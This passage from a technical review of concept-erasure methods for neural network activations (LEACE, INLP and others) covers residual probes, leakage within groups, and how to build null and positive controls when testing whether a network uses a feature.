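Adding noise to the earlier example shows the difference. Let $h = (y, y + e)$, where $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and $e$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 4. A regression probe puts all its weight on the noiseless first coordinate, but the covariance between $h$ and $y$ still points along (1, 1).

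| Eraser | Measures along | Subtracts along | Edited activation | Mean squared edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single probe direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | $(0,\; y + e)$ | 1 |
| Cross-covariance projection | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | $(-e/2,\; e/2)$ | 4 |
| LEACE | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | $(0,\; e)$ | 2 |

Deleting the probe's direction makes the smallest edit but leaves $y$ readable. The cross-covariance projection and LEACE both remove $y$. The projection's edit is twice as large as LEACE's because it also disturbs $e$, which might carry other information in a real network.

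That extra damage can be large. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. They fitted the erasers one layer at a time, because each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with the cross-covariance projection. The projection did more damage in all seven language models they tested, so a study that used it alone would have overstated how much the models depend on part of speech. Their version of the projection also skipped centring, which may explain some of the gap. INLP removes even more, deleting 360 dimensions on BERT where LEACE deleted 17.

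### What refitting the probe revealed

Jiang tested single-direction deletion and INLP on small networks trained for three tasks. In Parity, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In S3, each symbol rearranges three objects in one of two ways, and the network tracks which of the six arrangements they are in. In Dyck-2, the network reads two kinds of brackets and outputs how deeply they are nested, up to 10 levels.

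The networks had five architectures: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2) and two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU). Each had four layers and activations of 128 numbers. Each task had one probed feature, its correct answer, so the five architectures and three tasks gave 15 cells. Jiang trained four networks for each cell from different random seeds. Jiang measured each erasure drop as a share of the network's accuracy above chance, so a 100% drop means the network did no better than chance.

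Deleting one probe direction barely changed how accurately a new probe could decode the feature. On Mamba's last layer, accuracy for parity was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after it. On the first layer of the Dyck-2 transformer, accuracy was 1.000 both times. Accuracy changed by at most 0.02 in 58 of the 60 runs.

The accuracy drops from these deletions were therefore misleading. On Parity and S3 they ranged from 0 to 4.9%, which could be mistaken for evidence that the networks do not use the answer they output. On Dyck-2, one deletion removed close to a third of the task accuracy, although a new probe could still read the depth as well as before. An appendix reports single-direction drops of about 19% and 32% for Mamba and the transformer on Parity. These conflict with the 4.9% maximum, so it is less certain how large the error is than that there was one.

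INLP, with a limit of 100 directions, gave very different results. In nine of the ten Parity and S3 cells, the drop was between 78% and 98%, while deleting random subspaces of the same dimension caused a drop of at most 3.9%. In the remaining cell, Mamba on Parity, the drop averaged 46%, with a standard deviation of 40 points across the four copies.

These large drops are more useful as a positive control than as a discovery. In eight of the ten cells, Jiang edited the last layer, which is followed by little more than the output head. A nearly linear output head cannot produce an answer that no linear probe can find, so the experiment shows that deleting a single direction misses a dependence that must exist. One copy of Mamba is hard to reconcile with this. INLP deleted 23 directions and brought its residual probe to 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network still solved Parity. A nonlinear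 trace of the answer might explain this.

In seven of the ten cells, INLP also reached the 100-direction limit in at least one copy before the probe fell to chance. For the LSTM on Parity, the residual probe still scored 0.859, but the network had lost 96.5% of its above-chance accuracy. Loss of the parity information cannot explain this drop, because most of it was still present. INLP had apparently destroyed the form of it that the output head uses, which is the same fault that Jiang finds in single-direction deletion.

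The Dyck-2 results depend heavily on how many directions INLP deletes:

| Dyck-2 network | Drop, 32 probe directions (%) | Drop, 32 random (%) | Drop, 100 probe directions (%) | Drop, 100 random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 83 | 4 | 93 | 59 |
| Mamba | 56 | 3 | 70 | 31 |
| Mamba-2 | 67 | 1 | 85 | 35 |
| LSTM | 57 | 28 | 86 | 63 |
| GRU | 73 | 14 | 90 | 64 |

All five networks reached the limit of 100 directions, which is most of a 128-number activation. Deleting that many random directions is destructive in itself, so Jiang compares the networks at 32 directions, where the transformer and the state-space models show a clear difference between deleting probe directions and deleting random ones. The difference is weaker in the LSTM and GRU.

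Much of this difficulty comes from using INLP. By the LEACE result, removing one direction is enough to erase linear information about parity from the fitting data, while S3 needs at most five directions and Dyck-2 at most ten. Removing a random subspace of ten directions would probably do little harm, and the comparison would be much cleaner.

Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained networks, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose activations have 768 numbers. Four copies of each model were trained on each of two tasks, Parity and Dyck-2, for a total of 16 runs. INLP could delete up to 256 directions, but the residual probe reached chance in only 4 runs. On Parity, the drops averaged 71% for Pythia and 89% for Mamba, against 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces. On Dyck-2, deleting 256 random directions was enough to cause a 42% drop for Pythia. Jiang treats the drops from incomplete erasures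 as lower bounds on the drop from a complete one. That is reasonable if INLP continues until the erasure is complete, but a smaller edit that fully erases the feature could cause a smaller drop.

The choice of layer also matters. In the pretrained Mamba, a probe read bracket depth best at the last layer (99.0%), where deleting its direction caused a 0.7% drop. Four layers earlier, the same kind of deletion caused a 46% drop. If several layers tie for the best probe score, the chosen layer and the resulting drop change with the random seed. Jiang takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best. The probe and the eraser must also act on the same vector. Some software returns a Mamba layer's output in two parts that have to be added together, so a probe fitted to only one part reads a different vector from the one the eraser edits.

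### Running the residual probe

The original probe cannot replace the residual probe, because it fails on $(0, y)$ even though $y$ is still there. In Jiang's experiments, the check required one extra probe fit per cell.

The residual probe has to run on data that the eraser has not seen. LEACE makes the category means equal on its fitting data, so a linear probe trained and scored there is guaranteed to fail. He, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, where they used LEACE on face photographs to erase attributes such as smiling from the activations of four vision models, for 85 pairs of attributes. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.5 in every case on the fitting data, but averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs, depending on the model.

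The remainder comes from estimation error. LEACE estimates a direction in 768 dimensions from a finite sample, and the error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. The audit therefore needs separate data for fitting the eraser, training the residual probe and scoring that probe.

A clean erasure won't give exactly 0.5 on new data, so the researcher needs a pass mark and should set it before looking at any results. Repeated shuffles of the feature provide one, as they do for the original probe. He and colleagues set their pass marks this way for the tests described below, getting 0.523 for the faces and 0.578 for a smaller set of chest X-rays. A small test set produces a lenient pass mark, so the study should report the score as well as the verdict.

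Scores well below chance are also a failure. If a probe's AUROC is 0.3, reversing its output gives 0.7, so the feature is still readable. A common cause is an eraser fitted to all the data, including the test set. Suppose the eraser has made the two category means equal overall, and the residual probe is trained on 80% of the data and scored on the other 20%, with the same mix of categories in both parts. If the means happen to differ by 0.1 in the training part, they must differ by 0.4 in the opposite direction in the test part. The probe learns the small training difference and therefore tends to rank the test examples in the wrong order. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, therefore judge an eraser by the residual probe's distance from chance in either direction.

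### Traces that a linear probe cannot see

Two categories can have the same mean and still differ. Suppose that after erasure the singular nouns lie at −1 and +1 along some direction and the plural nouns at −3 and +3. Both categories average zero, so every linear probe fails, but a probe that squares the position separates them perfectly.

Such traces are common. After LEACE, the linear probe scored at most 0.554 on average on the face photographs, but a small neural network still recovered the erased attribute with an AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903. Avitan and colleagues tested LEACE on 13 language models for the concepts of gender, safety and sycophancy. After erasure, a new nonlinear probe was on average 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common answer.

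The layers after the edit are nonlinear, so they could use nonlinear information about the feature that a linear eraser leaves behind. If a linear probe is at chance after erasure and the task score does not fall, the network may still be using the feature in nonlinear form. A fall in task score larger than the one null erasers cause is easier to interpret, because it shows that the network depended on something in the deleted directions.

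The comparison between linear and nonlinear probes has to use the edited activations. Jiang compared the probes before the erasure at four key layers and found that the nonlinear probe was at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate. But the linear probes already scored above 99%, so this comparison could not have revealed a second, nonlinear copy of the information.

A nonlinear residual probe tests only for the kinds of pattern it can learn. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers built to defeat one family of nonlinear probes often fail against another. They suspect that no general method can stop every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated.

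### Leakage within groups

The residual probe can also fail to detect a feature across all inputs even though the feature remains readable among inputs that share the value of some other variable. He et al. call this conditional leakage. Let $d$ be 1 if a patient has a collapsed lung and 0 if not, and let $y$ be 1 if the patient has a chest tube and 0 if not. Half the patients have a tube, and 80% of those with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. If the activation is $h = (d, y)$, erasing $y$ with LEACE changes it to $(d - 0.6y,\; 0)$, plus a constant.

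The first number now averages 0.2 both for patients with a tube and for those without, so a linear probe cannot separate the two groups. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the number is 0.4 with a tube and 1 without. Among the other patients, it is −0.6 with a tube and 0 without, so anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can use the number to determine with certainty whether that patient has a tube.

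This follows from how covariance adds up across groups:

$$\Sigma_{hy} = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $q$ is the share of patients with a collapsed lung. The subscript 1 marks those patients and 0 marks the others. Within each group, $c$ is the cross-covariance, $\rho$ is the share with a tube, and $\mu$ is the mean activation. LEACE makes the total cross-covariance zero. If tubes are more common in one group and the activation still separates the groups linearly, the last term is not zero. The within-group terms must then cancel it, so they cannot both be zero.

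He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A tube was present in 39% of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung and 1% of the rest. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, the best probe on the activations of RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, scored only 0.804, so the activations seemed to contain no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the AUROC was still 0.771, down from 0.870 before LEACE and far above the pass mark of 0.578. On the faces, the equivalent figure averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 across the four models.

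Most of this leakage was nonlinear. A logistic probe given the diagnosis reached only 0.606 on the X-rays. Part of that score came from estimation error, but the probe still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups when the team fitted LEACE to the same images the probe was applied to.

The same mechanism can make an unused feature look used. Suppose a network in the example diagnoses a collapsed lung from the first coordinate and never reads the second. Before erasure, sick patients score 1 and healthy ones score 0. Afterwards, a sick patient with a tube scores 0.4 and a healthy one without a tube scores 0, so the gap between the two largest groups has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. If the activations are noisy, the network will make more mistakes. On the real X-rays, erasing the tube lowered a linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. A null eraser fitted to shuffled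 tube labels would not reproduce this drop, because the shuffled labels have no association with the diagnosis.

He and colleagues propose a variant, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the covariance within each group and leaves the association between the groups alone. In the example, it changes $(d, y)$ to $(d, 0.6d)$, which keeps the diagnosis intact and leaves the tube predictable only through it. On the X-rays, it brought the linear probe for the diagnosis back to 0.865. Leakage within groups stayed at 0.767 because TC-LEACE also cannot remove the nonlinear part. The benefit also depends on a strong association. Across the face attributes, most of which are only weakly related, the improvement was no longer significant in the planned test once the team corrected for 12 tests.

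If the feature correlates with the task's correct answer, an audit should run the residual probe within each answer category as well as overall. This requires enough examples of every combination of feature value and answer. In the X-ray data, each test set had only about 34 images showing a tube but no collapsed lung.

### Completeness against selectivity

An eraser that sets every activation to zero passes every residual probe, and one that changes nothing never harms an unrelated feature. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both failings. Completeness is the degree to which an edit removes the target feature, and selectivity is the degree to which it leaves other features alone. (This is a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and control labels.)

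Both measures use probes that output a probability for each value of a feature. After a perfect erasure, the probe for the target should give all $k$ values equal probability. Completeness for one activation is

$$C = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{p},\, u)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probe's output, $u$ gives every value the probability $1/k$, and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. If a probe for singular and plural still outputs 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. Selectivity compares a probe's output for another feature before and after the edit in a similar way, and equals 1 if nothing changed. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

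In the experiment, BERT had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and were meant to preserve the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). At the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses INLP's probes to switch the feature to its opposite value instead of removing it, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Three nonlinear switching methods scored between 0.73 and 0.89 for completeness but at most 0.40 for selectivity.

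INLP could still pass a residual probe despite its low completeness, because Canby and colleagues trained their probes on unedited activations and did not refit them. Such probes were never trained on activations without a grammatical number, and they acknowledge that the probes may give confident but meaningless answers there. The argument for not refitting is that the network's later layers aren't retrained after the edit either, so a new probe can find a copy of the feature that the existing network cannot use. An old probe is therefore closer to how a fixed network would process the edited activation, but a refitted probe is the stricter test of whether information remains, and an audit needs that test to interpret a missing drop.

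Studies of newer nonlinear erasers report both how much of the target feature remains and how much other information is lost. Avitan and colleagues find the change to an activation that would most reduce a nonlinear probe's ability to read the feature. They keep only the part of that change that follows the directions in which nearby natural activations vary, then repeat the process. To compare erasers, they limit how much accuracy a control feature may lose, such as a person's profession when the target is gender, and measure how much of the target feature each eraser leaves readable within that limit.

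With a limit of one percentage point, LEACE left 18.3 points of leakage and the paper's best version, MANCE++, left 1.6. With a limit of three points, MANCE++ left none on average. These averages include only the settings in which a method stayed within the limit, which MANCE++ did in 33 of 39 settings at one point and 37 at three. In another of the paper's comparisons, a rival method called Obliviator had no leakage, but only because its average covered just the 13 settings in which it stayed within the limit.

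*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains one network to compress an activation into a code that is statistically independent of the feature, and another to rebuild the activation from the code and the feature's value. The paper proves that if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is fully independent, the code has lost only the feature. The proof assumes that the feature is independent of everything else in the activation, which real features rarely are. On BERT's activations for short biographies, the method erased gender until a probe could guess it only about 56% of the time, roughly chance. Profession could still be predicted with 74% accuracy. After erasure with Obliviator, profession accuracy was 56%, or 61% when Obliviator could use the profession labels during erasure.

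Both teams measure damage only on labelled features, so other losses can go unnoticed. Such erasers are also difficult to use in an audit, because the network has to continue from the edited activation. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of dimensions from the original, in which case the next layer cannot accept it. Simai and colleagues' code first has to go back through the rebuilding network. An audit would have to supply the same feature value for every input at that step, since the true values would put the feature back.

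## Comparing the drop with meaningless erasures

Even when an erasure removes a feature completely, performance may drop because the erasure disturbed the layer, not because the network needed the feature. An audit therefore compares the drop with the drops caused by null erasers, which remove meaningless targets. The main difficulty is making the null erasers disturb the layer by a comparable amount. If they disturb it too little, the audit will count unused features as used, and if they disturb it too much, it will miss features the network depends on.

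### Building a null eraser

The simplest null eraser removes a random subspace. The researcher draws $k$ vectors with independent standard normal entries, turns them into perpendicular unit vectors, and subtracts each centred activation's projection onto their span. Every $k$-dimensional subspace is equally likely, and the choice does not depend on the data.

A researcher can also make a null eraser by fitting it to a shuffled or Gaussian target with the same code used for the real feature. This null repeats everything the real fitting procedure does, including its bugs. But if the eraser keeps only directions above some threshold, it may keep fewer for noise than for the real feature, so the researcher should set the number of directions by hand. If the data come in groups, the shuffle must preserve the grouping, as it must for the probe.

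The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the null-erased activations from the same test inputs and compares the real drop with the null drops from many draws.

### What a shuffled target removes

A shuffled target carries no information, so one might expect its eraser to remove a uniformly random direction. In fact it favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. Take a feature with a single column, and centre both the activations $h_i$ and the values $y_i$. After a shuffle $\pi$ of $n$ inputs, the eraser works from the sample covariance

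$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\, y_{\pi(i)}$$

Over all possible shuffles this averages zero, but a single shuffle almost never gives exactly zero. Each shuffled value has variance $\sigma_y^2$. Any two of them have covariance $-\sigma_y^2/(n-1)$, because the values sum to zero. Putting both into the sum, and using the fact that the activations also sum to zero, gives

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{c}) = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n-1}\,\Sigma_{hh}$$

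Gaussian targets give the same result with $n$ in place of $n-1$. The covariance of the noise in $\hat{c}$ is therefore proportional to that of the activations. If the activations have 100 times as much variance in one direction as in another, the noise is typically ten times as large in that direction.

Suppose an activation has 100 numbers, with variance 100 along one dominant direction and variance 1 along each of the other 99, for a total of 199. Erasing a uniformly random direction removes a variance of 1.99 on average, or 1% of the total. The noise vector $\hat{c}$ has about as much expected squared length along the dominant direction as along all the others combined. Erasing with the cross-covariance projection removes a variance of about 35 on average, or 18% of the total. In about a third of the draws, the deleted direction lies mostly along the dominant one. With ten independent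 columns of noise, the projection removes roughly nine tenths of the dominant direction almost every time.

If the later layers depend on the dominant direction, erasing with a shuffled target can do serious damage, while erasing a uniformly random direction does almost none. The same reasoning applies to the shuffled and Gaussian controls in the EEG audit, which uses this kind of projection.

LEACE behaves differently because it whitens the activations first, so the whitened noise $\Sigma_{hh}^{-1/2}\hat{c}$ has equal variance in every direction. The average squared edit is then the total variance divided by the number of dimensions (1.99 in the example), the same as for a uniformly random direction. LEACE still subtracts along $\hat{c}$, which leans towards the dominant direction, but it subtracts much less. A null fitted with one kind of eraser is therefore a poor comparison for a feature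 erased with the other.

### Random directions in amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase linguistic properties from BERT's last layer. As a null for each property, they removed the same number of random directions as INLP had. The unedited model predicted 94.1% of words correctly, helped by having the word itself in its input. Erasing coarse part of speech took 264 directions and lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions left it at 89.7%. Erasing named entities took 133 directions and lowered accuracy to 83.1%, compared with 92.6% for 133 random directions.

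The comparison was much less informative for dependency relations, the labels for how one word depends on another, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions. With so little of a layer left, it is hard to distinguish one erasure from another. Accuracy was 7.1% after INLP and 12.3% after removing random directions.

Amnesic Probing also tested whether INLP had removed more than the target property. It attached the property's true value to each edited activation as a learned vector, retrained the output layer, and checked whether accuracy recovered. The paper calls this a selectivity control, a third sense of "selectivity" in this literature. Accuracy reached only 73.8% for dependency relations, so INLP must have removed other information that word prediction needs. Fine-grained part of speech did not fully recover either, at 92.7%. Accuracy for the other four properties rose above the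 original 94.1%, but the same retraining on unedited activations added three to four points, so full recovery would mean reaching about 97%.

In an appendix, Elazar and colleagues test another null eraser, fitted to Hewitt and Liang's control labels, which give each distinct word one random tag. It harmed word prediction more than erasing random directions did, but less than the real erasure. They reject it as a control because it removes word identity, which the model needs to predict a word. A null target has to be unrelated to both the task and the feature.

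Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties with three erasers. Each entry gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent after the real erasure, then after removing the same nominal number of random directions:

| Eraser | Dependency relations | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
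|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal reduced performance more than the real erasure did for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish whether the model uses those two properties, but that mean projection and LEACE can.

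The null for INLP removed too many directions, though. INLP nominally removed 779 directions for dependency relations, more than the layer's 768 dimensions, so a null with 779 random directions deletes the whole activation. The real erasure lowered the rank of the test activations by only 629, from 739 to 110, presumably because many of its directions overlapped. For fine part of speech, the null removed 765 directions and the real erasure lowered the rank by 617. In the original study, removing 585 random directions left BERT with 56% accuracy, and removing 738 left it with 12%. Accuracy after removing 617 or 629 random directions would probably have been between those figures, in which case INLP would have done more damage than its null in all three cases.

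Mean projection and LEACE need only 12 to 45 directions, so their nulls avoid this problem but may have the opposite one. Removing a few dozen random directions from 768 hardly changes an activation. The average cosine similarity between edited and original activations was 0.97 to 0.99 after random removal matched to LEACE, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 after LEACE itself. Some of the extra damage from LEACE may therefore come from the larger size of its edits, and this comparison can't separate out that part. For fine part of speech, the drop was 23 points after LEACE and about a tenth of a point after its null, so size alone seems an unlikely explanation. For coarse part of speech, the drop after LEACE was only four points, so the case against that explanation is weaker. All these figures come from single runs.

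### What to match

A null eraser excludes an alternative explanation only if it shares the property that the explanation depends on.

| The null matches | Explanation it excludes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Rank actually removed | Losing that many dimensions is harmful | How much the activations vary along them |
| Variance removed | Losing that much variation is harmful | Which information the lost variation carried |
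| Size of the edit on each input | Any push of that length is harmful | Whether the pushed activation resembles a natural one |
| The data's own subspace | The real edit acts where the data vary, and the null does not | Variance, size, and overlap with the feature |

Random erasures are usually matched to the learned erasure by rank, which is the weakest of these criteria when the rank is low. In an activation of $d$ numbers, a uniformly random direction holds $1/d$ of the variance on average, and a learned direction usually holds more. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that learned directions held 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance in five sets of activations, while random directions averaged 0.05% to 0.26%. In every set, erasing the learned direction removed at least six times as much variance as erasing a random direction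 did on average, and more than erasing any of the 500 random directions did.

Comparing a concept's direction with random directions can produce large ratios that mean little. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares each concept's direction with ten random ones, over 472 pairs of concept and model. Deleting the concept's direction removed 66% of the separation between examples with and without the concept, a median of 2,552 times as much as deleting a random direction. But in a $d$-dimensional activation space, a random direction can remove only about $1/d$ of the separation, so nearly any direction related to the concept would remove far more. The experiment also measures only separation in the activations, so it does not address whether the network uses the concept.

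The same weakness may affect a more consequential result from Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf fine-tuned a language model in a way that normally makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, but removed a small subspace from its activations throughout training. The share of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank had no effect. Each activation has 5,120 dimensions, so a random subspace of rank eight, for example, would hold only about 0.16% of the variance. A random subspace that held as much variance as the real one would have been a stronger control.

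A researcher can match variance by drawing random directions from those along which the data vary most and keeping the ones that remove about as much variance as the real eraser. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) applies the same idea to the features of a sparse autoencoder, adding other features in random order until their combined contribution is about as long as the contribution being tested. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LEACE with random erasures of matched energy. At BERT's eleventh layer, the distance between paired sentences that differ in negation shrank by about 10% when LEACE erased negation and by 0.1% under the matched random erasures.

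For LEACE, and for any orthogonal projection around the mean, the average squared edit equals the variance removed, so matching one also matches the other. The equality fails if the eraser does not centre the data, because it then also removes part of the mean.

Matching the size of the edit on every input requires a different null. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers by replacing the output of one block with its average over a set of images. For the null, they took the change this made to each activation, shuffled its coordinates with one fixed permutation, and added the result instead. The null edit has the same length as the original at every position in every image, but is no longer aligned with what the block computed. The same method works for the change an eraser makes to each activation.

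The drawback of the permutation null is that it leaves the original information in place and adds a new disturbance. In the earlier example of an activation with one dominant direction, an eraser that deletes that direction makes an edit with a standard deviation of 10. If the permutation moves this edit into directions where natural activations have a standard deviation of 1, the network receives inputs unlike any in its training data, and the null is too harsh. Kousar and Zia mention this risk and check their results with a gentler null, which flips the sign of the edit in a random half of the coordinates, so large changes stay in the same coordinates. However, the other half of the edit is identical to the real one, so this null resembles the real ablation more than a null should.

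*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) studies edits meant to stop language models from revealing personal information. It notes that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the region that natural activations occupy, so an edit of fixed length along it might disrupt the model more than a natural edit would. The paper therefore adds a control that keeps the size and position of each edit but takes its direction from one of 20 other features in the same sparse autoencoder.

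*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) replaces uniformly random directions with directions built from random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, or from mixtures of real activations. It also corrects a fault in earlier work, which moved each activation towards another one. The direction of that move includes the negative of the original activation, so part of the edit shrinks the original activation.

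Removing a direction that the data hardly occupy has almost no effect, which makes the null too weak, but adding a fixed amount along the same direction can be very disruptive. In both cases, a random null eraser therefore has to act within the data's own subspace.

### The conceptor study

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, matched their random projections to their erasers in both rank and subspace. They erased seven traits, such as sycophancy, from three language models with activations of 1,536 to 4,096 dimensions. They fitted each eraser to only 120 activations, which can vary in at most 119 dimensions. A random direction in the full 4,096-dimensional space would have about 3% of its squared length in those 119 dimensions, so they drew their random projections from the space that the data occupy.

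Before erasure, new probes reached a balanced accuracy of 0.893, where 0.5 is chance. LEACE reduced this to 0.663, while a random projection of rank one left it at 0.893. Razdan and Balamurugan acknowledge that LEACE made the larger edit, at 7.9% of the variance compared with 2.1%. However, random projections of rank 20 made edits of 44% and still left accuracy at 0.891, so the size of LEACE's edit does not explain the drop in accuracy. The random figures average only three draws per model and trait. The models also generated no text after these erasures, so the experiment does not test whether the models use the traits.

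Razdan and Balamurugan's main experiment holds more things constant. It tests a steering method built on conceptors, which are soft filters fitted to the covariance of a set of activations. The method moves an activation away from the average for a trait, and the filter slightly weakens this push along the directions where activations with that trait vary most. They compared the edited model with one that received the same edit without the filter, rather than with the unedited model. In 12 combinations of model and trait, the filter changed the trait's average score by between −4.75 and +5.25 points out of 100, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero. An edit with several parts needs this kind of null because a comparison with a random direction can't show which part caused the effect.

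### When the null resembles the feature

Closer matching can make the null erase the feature itself. Suppose the feature lies along the dominant direction in the earlier example. No other direction has a variance of 100, and a null that removes a variance of at least 90 must have about 90% of its squared length along the feature, so it erases most of the feature. Shuffled targets can have the same problem, since they favour the dominant direction whether or not it is the feature. The null drop then includes damage from losing the feature, and erasing a feature that the network uses may not cause a larger drop than the null.

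Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how large this overlap can be. They built a steering vector for the language model Qwen3-14B by averaging the differences in activations between paired texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not. They then compared it with three sets of 320 null vectors. The first set was uniformly random, and the second was random within the eight directions along which the activations varied most. The third came from the same paired differences with the sign of each flipped at random, which shuffles the labels within pairs.

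They scaled the vectors so that each changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. This rules out the explanation that the real vector is just more disruptive in general. Matching the vectors' lengths would not rule it out, because a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others.

| Null vectors | 95th percentile of null effects | Draws above the real effect of 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector |
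|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Within the top eight directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

The real vector passed their test against the first two sets but failed it against the random-sign vectors. A quarter of the random-sign vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The four that beat it all had cosines above 0.80, which made them near copies of the vector they were meant to control for.

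More data would not fix this. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, and let $u$ be the unit vector along the average difference. With random signs, the sum's component along $u$ and its total length both grow with the square root of the number of pairs, so that factor cancels:

$$\text{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i^{\top} u)}{\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)}$$

Here rms is the root mean square over pairs. If each difference points mostly along the average difference, the random-sign vectors will too. For Qwen3-14B, $A$ was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58.

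The overlap matters more for erasure than for steering. A steering vector with a cosine of −0.9 pushes the model the opposite way, but deleting a direction has the same effect whatever its sign. Since the random signs are symmetric, erasing one of these vectors would delete a direction with an absolute cosine above 0.5 about half the time.

Luo and colleagues do not treat the overlap as proof that the random-sign test is invalid. A null that often contains the feature is a conservative comparison, so beating it is strong evidence. They recommend reporting how closely the null vectors align with the real one, which requires no further model runs. For an audit, it seems sensible to report both a null that is probably too weak and one that is probably too harsh. A feature that beats both is a much safer finding than one that beats only random directions. If a feature beats only random directions,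 the overlap helps show whether the harsher null was a fair test.

### Positive controls

All of these nulls guard against false claims of use, but they cannot show that the test would have detected existing use. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where the test apparently could not detect it.

Rozanova and colleagues chose a task in which a model reads a sentence and a copy with one noun phrase changed, then decides whether the second follows from the first. The answer depends on two known features, namely how the two noun phrases are related and whether the context reverses the inference. For example, "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I didn't see an animal" implies "I didn't see a dog". They used INLP to erase these features, separately and together, from the activation that enters the final classifier in each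 of five models. They also erased the correct answer itself.

| Model | Task accuracy before (%) | Change, both features erased | Change, answer erased | Answer probe before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, extra training on HELP | 79.8 | +0.3 | −1.6 | 78.1 → 40.6 |
| RoBERTa, double fine-tuning | 80.2 | −1.7 | −16.5 | 82.8 → 57.9 |
| RoBERTa | 57.4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | 73.6 → 58.3 |
| BERT, extra training on HELP | 45.9 | +13.7 | 0.0 | 47.1 → 47.4 |
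| BERT | 49.4 | +7.5 | 0.0 | 42.4 → 42.2 |

HELP is a dataset of similar inferences. The first model gets 80% of the questions right, but by the logic of amnesic probing, it uses neither of the features that determine the answer and hardly uses the answer itself.

Of the five models, the first provides the best evidence, because only it combines a large loss of readability with almost no loss of performance. In the two BERT models, the probe could barely read the answer before INLP and did no worse afterwards, so INLP had not erased it. In two of the RoBERTa models, the probe still scored about 58% after the erasure, well above the 41% in the first model, so the answer was probably still partly readable.

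Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too few dimensions from a highly redundant activation. They also assume that the final classifier is linear and so cannot use nonlinear traces. If it were linear, its 78% accuracy after erasure would mean that the answer was still linearly decodable and the erasure was incomplete. But RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear layer, which might have used a trace that the linear probes missed. In either case, the absence of a drop in this setup is not evidence that the model ignores a feature.

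Removing small numbers of random directions had no effect on these models, and neither did most of the real erasures. This looks like ordinary evidence that the models don't use the erased features. Only the positive control showed that the method could miss something the model must have.

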